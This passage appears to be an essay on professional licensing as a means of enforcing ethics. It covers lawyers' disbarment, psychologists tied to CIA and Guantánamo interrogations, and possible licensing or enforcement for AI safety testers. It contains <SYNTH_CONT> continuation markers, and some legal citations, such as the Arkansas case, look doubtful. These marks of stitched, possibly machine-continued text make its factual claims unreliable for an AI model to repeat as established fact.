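In Georgia, the maximum penalty for a lawyer who helps a client commit a crime is disbarment, which bars her from practicing law, whereas a programmer expelled from ACM can still work as a programmer. Lawyers licensed in Arkansas remain subject to the state's discipline while they work elsewhere, including abroad, under a rule in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n*.

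Licensing partly answers the argument that someone else will do the job if an adviser refuses. If every lawyer in a state would risk disbarment for doing the work, the next lawyer the client asks has the same reason to refuse as the first. The client could still look in another country, but for some work few suitable people will be left.

The threat of losing a license works only if a licensing board is willing to act. James Mitchell, a psychologist who helped design the CIA's brutal interrogation program, had already left the American Psychological Association, so the association couldn't expel him. In 2010 it told the Texas licensing board that he should lose his license if the accusations were true, but the board dismissed the complaint. Officials in New York declined to investigate an army psychologist who had worked on interrogations at Guantánamo, because they didn't consider that work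 the practice of psychology. A license for AI safety testers could have the same flaw if its definition of testing left out the work that most needed rules.

Licensing can also help a government control the people who might resist it. Chinese authorities have revoked the licenses of lawyers who defended dissidents. An autocracy that licensed AI safety testers might do the same to those who refused to test a censorship filter.

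Even without licenses to revoke, AI safety organizations have some ways to enforce a rule. Conferences and journals could turn away researchers who break it, as the transplant societies did with surgeons who used prisoners' organs. An employer could set up an ethics committee, as Lord Woolf recommended to the LSE, and write the committee's decisions into staff contracts. The employer could then dismiss a researcher who secretly advised an interior ministry, but it couldn't stop the ministry from hiring that researcher afterwards.
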